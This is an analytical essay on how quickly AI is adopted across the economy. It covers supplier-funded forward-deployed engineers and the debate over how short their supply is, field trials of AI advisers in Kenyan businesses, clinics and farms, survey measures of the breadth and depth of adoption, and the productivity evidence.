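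Writing the tests is partly organisational learning. For example, two receptionists may have filled in the same form differently for years. The engineer can point out the difference, but somebody at the practice has to decide which of them was right.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sends each client a "pod" of five or six engineers for about 45 days, according to Quartz (2026). Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon's AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers*, reports five to six pods instead, which would be a much bigger operation. On Quartz's figures, a pod could complete about eight projects a year. At the $188,000 salary that American employers typically advertise for the job, one project would cost about $127,000 in pay alone. That is $255 per employee for a firm of 500 people and $14,000 for a firm of nine.

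### What the suppliers have committed

Between April and July 2026, five large suppliers announced money or staff for this work.

| Supplier | Announced | Money | People | Intended customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 22 April | $750 million | Google engineers working beside its partners' staff | Clients of consulting and software firms |
| Anthropic, with investment firms | 4 May | Not stated in the announcement | Its own engineers and those of a new company | Mid-sized companies |
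| OpenAI | 11 May | More than $4 billion | About 150 to begin with | Organisations with complex operations |
| AWS | 30 June | $1 billion | Thousands, according to Quartz | Firms that have finished experimenting |
| Microsoft | 2 July | $2.5 billion | 6,000 | Large companies such as Unilever |

Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* gives a figure of $1.5 billion for Anthropic's venture, which brings the total to about $9.75 billion. The venture is now called Ode with Anthropic. According to Hellman & Friedman (2026), one of its investors, it grew out of Fractional AI, a services firm it acquired in May.

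These sums cover different kinds of spending. The Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls and 19 investment and consulting firms have joined, will spend part of its money on buying other firms. Google Cloud (2026) is paying for its partners' training and prototypes, and for incentives to use its products. Microsoft describes its Frontier Company as a new business, but Directions on Microsoft (2026), which follows Microsoft, reports that it looks like a reworked version of existing consulting units. Its 6,000 people include salespeople, and the money may not be new.

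Microsoft's commitment works out to about $417,000 for each of the 6,000 people it would place in customers' offices. That would cover a little over two years' pay at the usual advertised salary, before travel and other costs. The sum is large, but not enough to keep them there for a decade.

### How short is the supply?

Employers are looking for more of these engineers. According to figures from the labour-data company Lightcast, reported in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026), American job postings for them rose by more than 1,000% between January and August 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, while postings for all technology jobs rose by 13%. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, which uses a different set of postings, found a rise of more than 15 times in a year.

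The growth started from a small base. Nazarova reports just over 7,300 American postings in the first nine months of 2026, so if Lightcast's growth rate is right, there were only several hundred a year earlier. Some of the rise may also come from new names for old jobs, as at Palantir in 2011. Even counts for a single company vary with the job titles included. In early September 2026 Fore found around four dozen forward-deployed openings at Palantir, while Valletta Software's *Forward Deployed Engineer Jobs* (2026), published five days later, listed 77.

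Pay is stronger evidence because it costs employers money. Lightcast's median advertised salary for forward-deployed engineers was more than $188,000, about 30% above the $145,000 for software engineers. Part of this premium reflects experience, since LinkUp describes the jobs as senior. A shortage should also make the premium grow, but one year's figures cannot show whether it has.

Customers have also complained. Andrew Palmer, a chief information officer at the insurer Liberty Mutual, told CIO Dive that Anthropic has "everyone asking them for help" and that it is very hard to compete for its attention. As a buyer, he has nothing to gain from exaggerating the problem, so his account is more credible than a supplier's. But it is only one company's experience with Anthropic, and competent help may have been available elsewhere.

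### Where the figure of 2,000 engineers comes from

The most often quoted estimate is that only about 2,000 engineers in the United States can reliably get financial results from AI. The executive search firm Christian & Timbers published it in the summer of 2026. Between January and June, the firm used LinkedIn, professional contacts and records of past projects to identify more than 17,000 American forward-deployed engineers. It then estimated how many had repeatedly put AI into use inside a large company with measurable financial results. Two methods, including an analysis of more than 300 engineers, each gave about 2,000. The firm also interviewed more than 250 executives at 180 companies.

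The definition of the "elite" is a problem because an engineer's record depends on the customer as well as on skill, and the firm's release gives no minimum number of successes. If every engineer had completed three projects, and each project had an even chance of paying off regardless of who did it, one in eight of the 17,000 engineers, or 2,125, would have three successes out of three. Luck alone could therefore produce an elite of about the reported size.

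Christian & Timbers also found that fewer than one in five companies were getting meaningful returns from AI agents, and it blames the lack of elite engineers. But weak returns could instead explain the lack of engineers, since few can have a record of getting returns from AI if most firms aren't getting them yet. We would expect these two figures whether weak returns explain slow adoption or advisers are scarce.

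Nearly 80% of the elite group had worked at Palantir or had professional roots there. Palantir's training may be unusually good. The company also used the job title years before its rivals, so its former staff have had the longest time to build a record.

Google Cloud, by contrast, advertises that its consulting partners have more than 330,000 experts trained to deploy its AI for customers. That is 165 times the size of the supposed elite, but the figure is worldwide and "trained" may mean no more than a short course. How scarce advisers appear depends heavily on which figure is used. If Microsoft's 6,000 people all worked in pods like those at AWS, they could complete about 8,900 projects a year, and America's 20,000 largest firms would need more than two years to get one each. If all 330,000 experts were equally capable and worked in the United States, they could staff three pods at each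 of those firms at once.

### Why sellers like the idea of a shortage

Both figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the question. Christian & Timbers is paid to recruit people who are hard to find. It also builds teams of elite forward-deployed engineers for clients and has launched CT Labs, which sells AI consulting and delivery. Jeff Christian, the founder of Christian & Timbers, sums up the study by saying, "Companies don't have an AI problem. They have a talent problem." Google Cloud has the opposite interest, because customers are more likely to buy its AI if they believe that help is easy to get.

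AI suppliers also have a commercial reason to blame disappointing results on a lack of advice. Customers who decide that AI isn't worth the money will stop buying it, but those who decide that their staff need help may buy more AI and the help too. Hellman & Friedman's release introducing Ode, a company that sells access to good AI engineers, describes such engineers as until now "effectively inaccessible for most organizations".

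Spending billions of dollars is stronger evidence than such statements. But a supplier can gain from sending in engineers even if their advice is worth less than it costs, because a successful project may bring years of payments for the model. JC Christian, another co-founder of the search firm, says in Washington Technology's *A subset of the tech talent supply crunch to watch out for* (2026) that the AI laboratories' fortunes depend on how many large organisations adopt their technology, and that those customers need to see value to keep spending. In this respect the engineers resemble the salesmen who made a great many visits to doctors to promote tetracycline.

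The investment shows that the suppliers believe their models will not spread fast enough without human advisers. This belief is some evidence against the most optimistic version of the rapid view, because these companies know best what their next models can do.

If suppliers charge customers less than the engineers cost, they also make adoption cheaper. Higher adoption among customers who get an engineer would then be partly due to the discount, as in the farm programmes that handed out free seed. If customers paid the full price year after year, that would be much better evidence that they need the advice.

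### A lasting limit or a passing one?

The supply of AI advisers has already responded to demand, although part of the response was the same people changing employers. OpenAI's Deployment Company got its first 150 engineers and specialists by agreeing to buy the consulting firm Tomoro. In July it agreed to buy another, Northslope, which took it to hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Three months earlier, Google Cloud had named Northslope among the partners that would help its own customers, so the purchase moved engineers to OpenAI without increasing the total number in the economy. AWS similarly planned to fill some of its posts with staff from elsewhere in Amazon.

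New engineers have to be trained. JC Christian proposes easing the shortage by having junior engineers work under elite ones. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, thinks careers advisers should steer students towards the job, The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports. But LinkUp finds that the advertised posts require senior skills and are not entry-level. Employers apparently want experience that few people have had time to gain, and would prefer that someone else provide it.

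By a rough calculation, a shortage of elite engineers would last a few years unless demand grew as quickly as their number. Three 45-day projects take a junior engineer about four and a half months. If the financial results of the last project take another six months to appear, the engineer could have a record of three successes in under a year. Suppose each of the 2,000 elite engineers trains two juniors a year, half of the juniors succeed, and the successful ones then train others. The group would double every year and reach 16,000 after three years, about the number of forward-deployed engineers of all kinds today. On the demand side, Christian & Timbers estimates that the big suppliers' plans alone will require 8,500 to 10,000 more engineers.

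Existing consulting firms could also supply more advisers. Jennifer Hamel, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told CIO Dive that forward-deployed engineering is not very different from the long-standing practice of lending consultants to clients. AWS is already extending its scheme to consulting firms. *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners* (Pinapala) describes dedicated teams inside these firms that will use shared tools, so that each project makes the next one easier.

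Customers can also train their own people. The American insurer Travelers keeps a central team of AI specialists and temporarily places them in the teams that run its products. The specialists share what they know, then bring back anything other teams could reuse. Liberty Mutual is also developing its own talent because outside help is hard to get. The roofing firm with nine employees cannot afford to do this, and none of the five suppliers has aimed its programme at firms of that size. Anthropic's venture comes closest, with community banks and regional health systems among its examples.

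The number of advisers the economy needs also depends on whether customers can manage once the engineers have left. Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, predicts that seven in ten large organisations will have to abandon AI agent projects led by these engineers, because they lack the skills to keep the projects going or because the costs are too high. This is only a forecast, but the Indian textile mills also lost part of their gains as managers changed. If AI projects lose their gains in the same way, firms will need advisers repeatedly.

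Amazon says its engineers avoid this by having a customer's staff first watch, then build alongside them, then run the system alone. It says the engineers also record how the business works in a form AI agents can consult, so the knowledge does not leave with an employee. If this works, it would fix the weakness that undid some of the mills' progress. The announcement names satisfied customers, such as the National Football League, but none that Amazon's engineers left long enough ago to test the claim.

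If the shortage lasts, the 30% pay premium should hold or widen through 2027 while waiting times for projects grow. A shrinking premium would suggest that supply has caught up or that customers have lost interest. If the number of projects also fell, that would suggest lost interest.

### How much of the engineers' work AI already does

AWS uses AI agents to do part of the engineers' job. According to Amazon, the agents speed up every phase of a project while people check and direct them, which has cut the time from months to days. That seems to conflict with Quartz's report of 45-day stays, but both may be right if the agents build a system in days and the customer needs the remaining weeks to check it, approve it and learn to use it. Bun's conversion followed that pattern.

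This makes each engineer more productive but still requires an engineer. A small firm would benefit more from an AI that could replace the engineer by working out where the firm should use AI and talking its staff through the changes. The trial with 515 start-ups gives an early reason to doubt that AI can do this. Founders in both groups could have asked an AI model where it would help, yet those who saw worked examples in a class still found more uses.

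Three projects in poorer countries have more directly tried AI as an adviser. They are useful tests because the people they served had little access to human experts.

### Business advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 640 Kenyan small-business owners. Half received an AI business mentor that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions through WhatsApp. The other half received a standard business guide. The researchers tracked revenue and profits over five months.

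On average the mentor made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing better than most at the start improved by just over 15% with the mentor, while those who had been doing worse ended up about 8% behind similar owners without it. If the two groups were the same size, these figures would average out to a gain of 3 or 4%, too small for a trial of this size to distinguish from zero. The 15% and 8% are also imprecise, because each comes from comparing only about 160 businesses with the mentor to about 160 without it.

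Both kinds of owner asked the mentor for help. In an exploratory analysis of the messages, the researchers found that the weaker owners tended to ask about harder problems. The weaker owners may also have differed in how well they judged the answers. Suppose the mentor suggests a discount to a shopkeeper who wants more customers. An owner with healthy margins can try it for a week and stop, but one who already earns almost nothing on each sale may lose money on every customer the discount brings in.

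A good human adviser would probably have asked to see the accounts before suggesting a discount, but the AI mentor knew only what the owner typed. This is a serious problem for the hope that AI will help firms that advisers never reach, because the firms that can least afford a consultant may also be the worst at telling good advice from bad.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built advice into clinicians' normal work so they didn't have to ask for it. Its AI Consult tool runs inside the electronic medical record and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to review each visit as the clinician records it. A green signal means the tool found no problems, yellow marks something the clinician may want to check, and red marks a possible safety problem. The clinician makes the final decision.

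*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the AI tool with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups. Independent doctors then reviewed the records of more than 5,000 of the visits for errors.

| Measure | Clinicians with AI Consult, compared with the others |
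|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors | 16% fewer |
| Treatment errors | 13% fewer |
| Patients who later reported not feeling better | 3.8% against 4.3%, which could be due to chance |

Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, and the researchers estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 of them. That is 5.5 visits in every hundred, close to the typical gain of 5.6 points from sending a pharmacist or other visitor to a doctor's office. The measures differ, so the match is partly a coincidence, but AI Consult reached every visit without anyone travelling to a clinic.

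Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool's results required active work to get clinicians to use it. Penda appointed staff to promote the tool to their colleagues, measured how clinicians responded to its warnings and recognised those who used it well. In the group with the tool, the share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place fell from more than a third to about a fifth. In the other group, where the software recorded warnings without showing them, the share stayed at around 40%.

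Penda did not randomly assign coaching, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the coaching and how much from clinicians getting used to the tool. The reviewers also worked from written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was. OpenAI employees wrote the study with Penda's staff, and the model was OpenAI's own. The random assignment of the tool and the independent reviewers make the main result harder to dismiss, but both partners had an interest in a good result.

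The Penda study supports only the claim that AI can do part of an adviser's job. The AI supplied the medical knowledge, which would otherwise have required a scarce specialist. Penda's own staff, who are easier to find, supplied the encouragement. Similarly, an accountancy firm might not need a consultant to check its tax returns but still need a respected partner to ask each week why people are ignoring the AI's warnings.

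### Farmer.Chat and the person who introduces it

Digital Green, a non-profit that works with farmers, runs Farmer.Chat, an AI service that answers farming questions in local languages using a library of agricultural material. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues report in *Farmer.Chat* (2024) that the service had reached more than 15,000 farmers in four countries and answered more than 300,000 questions, about 20 for each farmer. An extension agent who made 1,000 farm visits a year and answered one question at each would need 300 years to answer as many.

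Farmers trusted the service more when someone they already knew introduced it. This evidence is weaker than that from the two Kenyan trials because Digital Green evaluated its own service, using records of use and conversations with users, with no randomly chosen comparison group. Farmers who have a friendly extension agent may be more open to advice of any kind. The evaluation also cannot show whether harvests improved, and farmers used the telephone service in Gujarat for hours without any clear gain in yields.

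Even if the finding is right, advisers could still save a lot of time. At four farm visits a day, an agent responsible for 1,500 farmers needs a year and a half to see them all. If the agent only had to introduce the service and vouch for it instead of teaching, and this took 20 minutes per farmer, reaching everyone would take about 500 hours, or three months. Introducing farmers in groups would be faster still.

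### How far the old results still bind

The trials used models from 2023 to 2025, and today's are much better. Whether the results still hold depends on why each adviser fell short.

GPT-4's limitations probably contributed to the poor results for weaker owners in the business trial, since they asked the hardest questions and a better model would have answered them better. Current agents can also ask questions before giving advice and read a firm's accounts if they are kept on a computer. A shopkeeper with a paper notebook would still have to type the figures in. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that current AI advice harms struggling businesses, but better models do not show that it now helps them.

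At Penda, the model was already good enough to reduce errors, and the difficulty was getting people to act on its warnings. A newer model should raise fewer false alarms, which would give clinicians more reason to pay attention, but it would not give them more time or make managers care about the results. The difficulty of getting people to act therefore seems likely to persist as models improve, which agrees with what happened when medical practices got electronic records without much help.

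The Farmer.Chat result has least to do with the model's ability. Trust may still grow as people get used to AI. A farmer whose neighbour has had good advice from a service may not need an agent to introduce it, just as neighbours persuaded Iowa's farmers to plant hybrid corn.

A trial with a current model could separate these explanations by randomly assigning firms to four groups. One would get an AI adviser, one an AI adviser and a monthly visit from a person, one the monthly visits without the AI, and one nothing. If the first group did as well as the second, a shortage of human advisers would soon stop mattering. If only the second group gained, AI would still let each adviser help more firms, because a monthly conversation takes far less time than 45 days with five engineers. The trial would need to include badly run firms as well as keen ones, since the results for Kenyan entrepreneurs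 showed that an average can hide harm to some of the people advised.

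## How fast AI is spreading, by breadth and by depth

Estimates of AI use in surveys from 2026 range from about 5% to nearly 90%, depending on what the researchers counted. In the American figures, the share is smaller for measures of deeper use.

The broadest figure is the share of people who have ever tried generative AI, which produces text, code or pictures. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports this share from a survey by a trade association for technology companies. The best source on workers and their hours is Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming built from repeated national surveys of adults aged 18 to 64. The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) collects the results. Until late 2025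 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, which is the closest thing to a national measure of use in core processes. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives those older results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) covers output, using a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

| Measure | Newest figure | What counts | Source |
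|---|---|---|---|
| People who have tried AI | 75% of US adults, November 2026 | Ever used generative AI | Wham |
| Workers who use it | 40.5%, August 2026 | Used generative AI for their job | Harvard University |
| Firms that use it | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 | Used any AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Kent Applied |
| Share of work hours | 5.3%, August 2026 | Hours spent using generative AI, out of all hours worked | Harvard University |
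| Use in core processes | About 10% of firms, late 2025 | Used any AI to produce goods or services in the last two weeks | Tabarrok |
| Output | Nine in ten executives see no effect, early 2026 | Effect on their own firm's productivity or jobs over three years | Yotzov and colleagues |

The most informative drop is from the share of workers who use AI to the share of work hours spent using it. If 40.5% of workers use AI and it takes up 5.3% of all work hours, the average user spends about 13% of working time with it, or five hours of a 40-hour week. The tracker estimates that AI saves 2.1% of all hours, or about two hours a week for each user. Workers in the trade association's survey said AI saved them around six hours a week, according to Telecompaper's *GenAI now used by 75 percent of US adults*, which is more time than the tracker's users spend with AI. Both figures rely on people's own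 estimates, but the association's members have more to gain from a high one.

The figure for core processes is dated and rough. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in "any of its business functions". The share saying yes rose from about 10% to about 17%, which suggests that around four in ten of the firms using AI did so only in supporting functions, such as advertising or bookkeeping. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer. Neither figure shows whether a firm has redesigned how it works, because an accountancy firm that drafts emails with AI and one that has rebuilt its tax work around it both count as using AI.

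In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that weak returns explain slow adoption. Two payroll clerks with nearly the same work should gain about the same from AI, yet often only one of them uses it. As with the farmers around Scranton and Grand Junction, something other than profit must explain the difference, though it could as easily be an employer's ban as a lack of know-how.

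### Why the figures differ

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 workers, one firm employs 910 people and nine others employ ten each. Only the large firm uses AI, and 300 of its staff use it for four hours of a 40-hour week. Accurate surveys could report adoption as 10% if they counted firms, 91% if they weighted each firm by its staff, 30% if they counted workers, and 3% if they counted working hours.

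At the end of 2025, three surveys estimated US AI adoption at 18%, 41% and 78% (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). The estimates differ because the lowest counts every firm equally, the middle one counts workers, and the highest weights firms by headcount (Brown, 2026, *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*).

Estimates of AI use also depend on how often someone must use it to count as a user. Gallup found early in 2026 that 50% of employees used AI in their job at least a few times a year. Only 28% used it a few times a week or more, and 13% used it daily, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026).

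Some surveys also cover firms that are not typical. The consultancy McKinsey found that nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI, but 36% of those respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the businesses on its platform paid for an AI product in September 2026. Those businesses are not typical either, and the figure excludes staff use of free tools.

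Firm size makes less difference to the breadth of AI use than the McKinsey figure suggests. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six Census surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, against 21.1% of firms with five to nine. That two-to-one gap is surprisingly narrow, given that a firm with 300 staff has many more people who might use AI than a firm with seven. Firms with one to four employees were more likely to use AI than those with five to 19.

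### Growth in breadth and in depth

Since the Census Bureau settled on its broader question, the share of firms using AI has risen from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The odds of adoption went from 0.209 to 0.326 in 0.88 years, so in the logistic formula

r = ln(0.326/0.209) / 0.88 ≈ 0.5 a year.

At that rate, half of American firms would use AI by about the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033, if nearly all firms eventually adopt it. On the older question, the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, which also implies an r of about 0.5. AI models improved greatly over those three years, but firms did not start adopting them faster.

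The Bureau changed its wording again in October 2026 because an executive order required federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The next two surveys found 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name does not seem to have confused many respondents.

Firms have also predicted their own adoption well. In the survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI, and firms' plans implied that 22% would within six months. In late July, 21.8% did. If a lack of advice were stopping many firms that had decided to adopt AI, adoption would have fallen short of those plans. But firms may have planned modestly because they knew how little help they could get.

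Depth is harder to track, partly because the newest figures fell. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their job in May 2026, and it took up 6.3% of work hours. In August, the figures were 40.5% and 5.3%. Adoption among firms kept rising over the same months, so the drop seems more likely to come from chance differences between samples or summer holidays than from a real decline.

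Up to May, most of the growth in hours spent using AI at work came from new users. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* shows that the share of workers who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, a factor of 1.39. AI's share of work hours rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over the same period, a factor of 1.54. The average weekly user therefore spent only about 11% more time with AI (1.54 / 1.39) than nearly two years earlier.

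Hours of use may be a poor measure of depth from now on. When a worker gives an agent a task in the evening and reads the result the next morning, the survey counts the few minutes the worker spent assigning and checking the task, but not the time the agent spent on it.

### How organisations use ChatGPT

Suppliers' own records don't depend on what people remember. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses records from January 2024 to March 2026 of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that an organisation buys and manages for its staff. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI and the other two were its paid contractors. They linked the records to job titles for 1,764 organisations and to the financial accounts of 417 listed American companies. Software sorted 8.7 million messages into 60 kinds of task so that no researcher had to read them.

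The amount of text ChatGPT produced for these customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Organisations that had joined by June 2025 accounted for about half of the growth, and the text produced for them rose about fourfold. This is far faster than the growth in hours per worker. Some of the increase may come from newer models writing longer answers, which raises the count even if people do no more with ChatGPT.

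Use sped up early in 2026 among all customers at once, whether they had joined two years earlier or a few months earlier. If each organisation were slowly learning where AI helped, older and newer customers should have sped up at different times. Chatterji and colleagues think the cause was something that affected all customers. Better models or new features would fit, and would support the view that suppliers can deepen use without sending anyone to explain AI to customers.

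In 2024, the median listed company that bought ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees and spent $113 million on research and development, against 424 employees and $10 million at other listed companies. Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt it in a given year. Companies that had previously spent more per employee on research, software, or selling and administration, which the researchers treat as signs of organisational skill, were also more likely to adopt it. These patterns fit the idea that firms need complementary investment before they benefit from AI, but they fit the returns view equally well, because companies that spend heavily on research and office work have more tasks that AI can do. Some of the companies that didn't buy ChatGPT Enterprise probably use a rival's AI.

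Large companies were more likely to buy the product but used it less per employee. The heaviest users had higher revenue and market value per employee than light users, even among companies of similar size in the same industry. After the researchers accounted for more of the differences between companies, the difference in revenue could be due to chance. The records also can't show whether heavy use made companies successful or successful companies could afford heavy use.

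Six months after the average organisation joined ChatGPT, managers and directors made up about 24% of its weekly users, and engineers and other technical staff about 11%. Early-career workers were only 7% of users, but each sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer. In a given week, more than half of users wrote documents with ChatGPT, and nearly half used it for technical computer work. These two uses dominated in every industry. Finance firms used it more for tax and market research than other firms did, but these tasks were a small share of the total.

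Chatterji and colleagues conclude that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment". They use "deployment" to mean spreading use through a firm's work, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor use it to mean putting a capability into a product. Their data on use support this conclusion, because organisations with the same tool used it in very different amounts. They did not measure output, so their claim that gains will take years to arrive is based on the history of earlier technologies.

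### Uneven use between places and firms

Anthropic has published similar records for its Claude models. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, divided each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means that Claude use per working-age person matches the world average.

| Place | Score, August 2025 |
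|---|---|
| Israel | 7 |
| Singapore | 4.57 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

The average working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. Within the United States, usage relative to working-age population was highest in Washington DC (3.82) and Utah (3.78), ahead of California.

Countries also differed in what they used AI for. Coding made up more than half of conversations in India, compared with about a third worldwide, while countries with heavier use had more conversations about education, science and business. Programmers seem to adopt AI first, with other occupations following as use per head grows. These figures cover one supplier that is especially popular with programmers, and they are more than a year old.

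Companies can also connect Claude to their own software, so that a program sends it work without anyone typing. Firms handed over whole tasks in 77% of this use, while people did so in about half of ordinary conversations. The tasks firms sent most often tended to be expensive ones, and Appel and colleagues concluded that what a model could do mattered more to these firms than its price. But the records leave out the firms most sensitive to price, because those that found Claude too expensive had not connected it.

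The report also found that sophisticated tasks needed a lot of background information. To answer a disputed insurance claim, for example, a model needs the policy, notes from phone calls and scanned letters. If these are in separate systems, somebody has to bring them together first. Appel and colleagues suggest that the cost of modernising data and collecting what employees know may hold back adoption at some firms. Amodei made a similar point about large companies and their old software.

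AI use varies less across American industries than across countries. In the Census surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, 39.7% of information-sector firms used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and about 14% in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

### What spending shows

Spending is rising faster than any measure of use. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is a twelvefold rise. Growth over the previous quarter was about 47%, and a year at that pace would give

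1.47⁴ ≈ 4.7,

or 4.7-fold growth. To reach twelvefold overall, revenue must have roughly doubled in each of the three quarters before, so growth has slowed sharply. Even 4.7-fold is enormous beside the share of firms using AI, which grew by about 40% in most of a year. Existing customers must be buying much more, or Anthropic must be winning customers from its rivals.

Revenue measures what customers paid, which may be much more or much less than the benefit. Suppose two law firms each pay £200,000 a year for AI. One saves £1 million of its lawyers' time and the other saves £150,000. The supplier earns the same from both, though the second firm has lost £50,000. The second firm may cancel, so several years of rising revenue would be decent evidence that most customers gain. But many of today's customers have been paying for only a year or two, and a firm that expects to learn from early losses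 will go on paying for a while. Benaich reports that in McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents, or fewer than half of those whose organisations used AI, credited it with some positive effect on profits.

Revenue can also understate AI's benefits. A worker who uses a free chatbot adds no revenue, and when competition halves the price of a model, customers gain but revenue may fall.

The totals are still small for a technology meant to transform the economy. At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic would earn $68 billion a year, a little over 0.1% of the $50 trillion that Patel says employers worldwide pay in wages.

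### From use to output

Programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily, so the effect on output should appear first in their work. But in a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, reported by MIT Sloan, a rise of up to 180% in coding led to only 30% more releases, and downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law gives an idea of how this could happen. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, and releases rise by a factor of 1.3. Then the share s of the work that is coding satisfies

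1 / ((1 − s) + s/2.8) = 1.3,

which gives s ≈ 0.36. If coding is about a third of the work of releasing software, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56% or so. The 180% is also the top of a range, and programmers may use cheap code on projects that matter less, which would explain the downloads.

Productivity gains from AI also shrink as studies get closer to ordinary work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which AI raised productivity by 20 to 60% in controlled experiments and by 15 to 30% in real workplaces. Gains were generally lower still where researchers observed firms introducing AI, and established companies often changed little about how they were organised.

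Even if workers' estimates are right, the effect on the whole economy should be small. Saving 2.1% of work hours would raise output per hour by about 2.1% if every saved hour went into equally useful work. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than 0.6% a year, which is hard to distinguish from the usual ups and downs in productivity growth. Some of the saved time surely goes into longer breaks or more careful work.

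Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and predicted that it would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is less than the share of their time that workers say AI already saves them. Either workers exaggerate, or much of the time they save does not become output that their bosses would notice. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) also found that measured gains at American firms lagged behind the gains executives perceived.

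Tabarrok reports that in the Census survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases.

Furman's doubts about the productivity gains are therefore consistent with what firms report. He estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These increases in GDP come from spending on AI and would have appeared even if nobody had yet used it productively. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues attribute this mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

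The small effects measured so far don't rule out larger ones later. Some firms may be in the dip of the J-curve, when productivity falls before it rises, and the survey of executives came before most firms had used agents that can work for a whole day.

### Comparisons with earlier technologies

According to the GenAI Adoption Tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. Appel and colleagues note that most American homes did not have a personal computer until about 20 years after the first mass-market model went on sale in 1981. The internet took around five years to reach a level of adoption that AI reached in two.

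These comparisons are a fair guide to how soon people try a technology. They are less informative about AI itself, because AI reached people through the computers, phones and internet connections that the earlier technologies had already put in place. An office could try ChatGPT in 2023 by opening a web page, while an office that bought its first computer in 1985 paid for a machine, a desk and a typing course.

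The tracker compares the number of users but not their hours. When 44% of workers used a computer, computers would have taken up about 15% of work hours if each user spent a third of the day on one, which is only a guess. In May 2026 a similar share of workers used AI, for 6.3% of work hours. If the guess is roughly right, computers and AI would have had quite different effects on the economy despite having similar shares of users.

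AI is better compared with earlier technologies by depth, meaning how much of the work has switched to the new technology. Griliches measured the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed, and Devine measured the share of factory power that came from electric motors. The comparable figure for AI is the share of work hours in which it is used.

| Technology and measure | r (per year) | Years from 10% to 90% |
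|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, share of Iowa's corn land | 1.02 | 4 |
| AI, share of US firms | 0.5 | 9 |
| AI, share of US work hours, 2024 to May 2026 | 0.26 | 17 |
| AI, share of US work hours, 2024 to August 2026 | 0.13 | 33 |
| Electric motors, share of factory power | 0.14 | 31 |

Measured by the share of firms using it, AI is spreading more than three times as fast as electric motors did. Measured by the share of work hours, it is spreading about twice as fast if the series ends in May and no faster if it includes August. One more survey could change both hours-based estimates considerably, and they assume that AI will eventually be used in almost every hour of work, though nobody knows whether it will. They also leave out work that agents do unattended. The share of finished work produced by agents, such as insurance claims settled or tax returns prepared, would be more comparable to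 the factory records, but none of the national surveys used here collects it.

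## What adoption lags imply for takeoff speed

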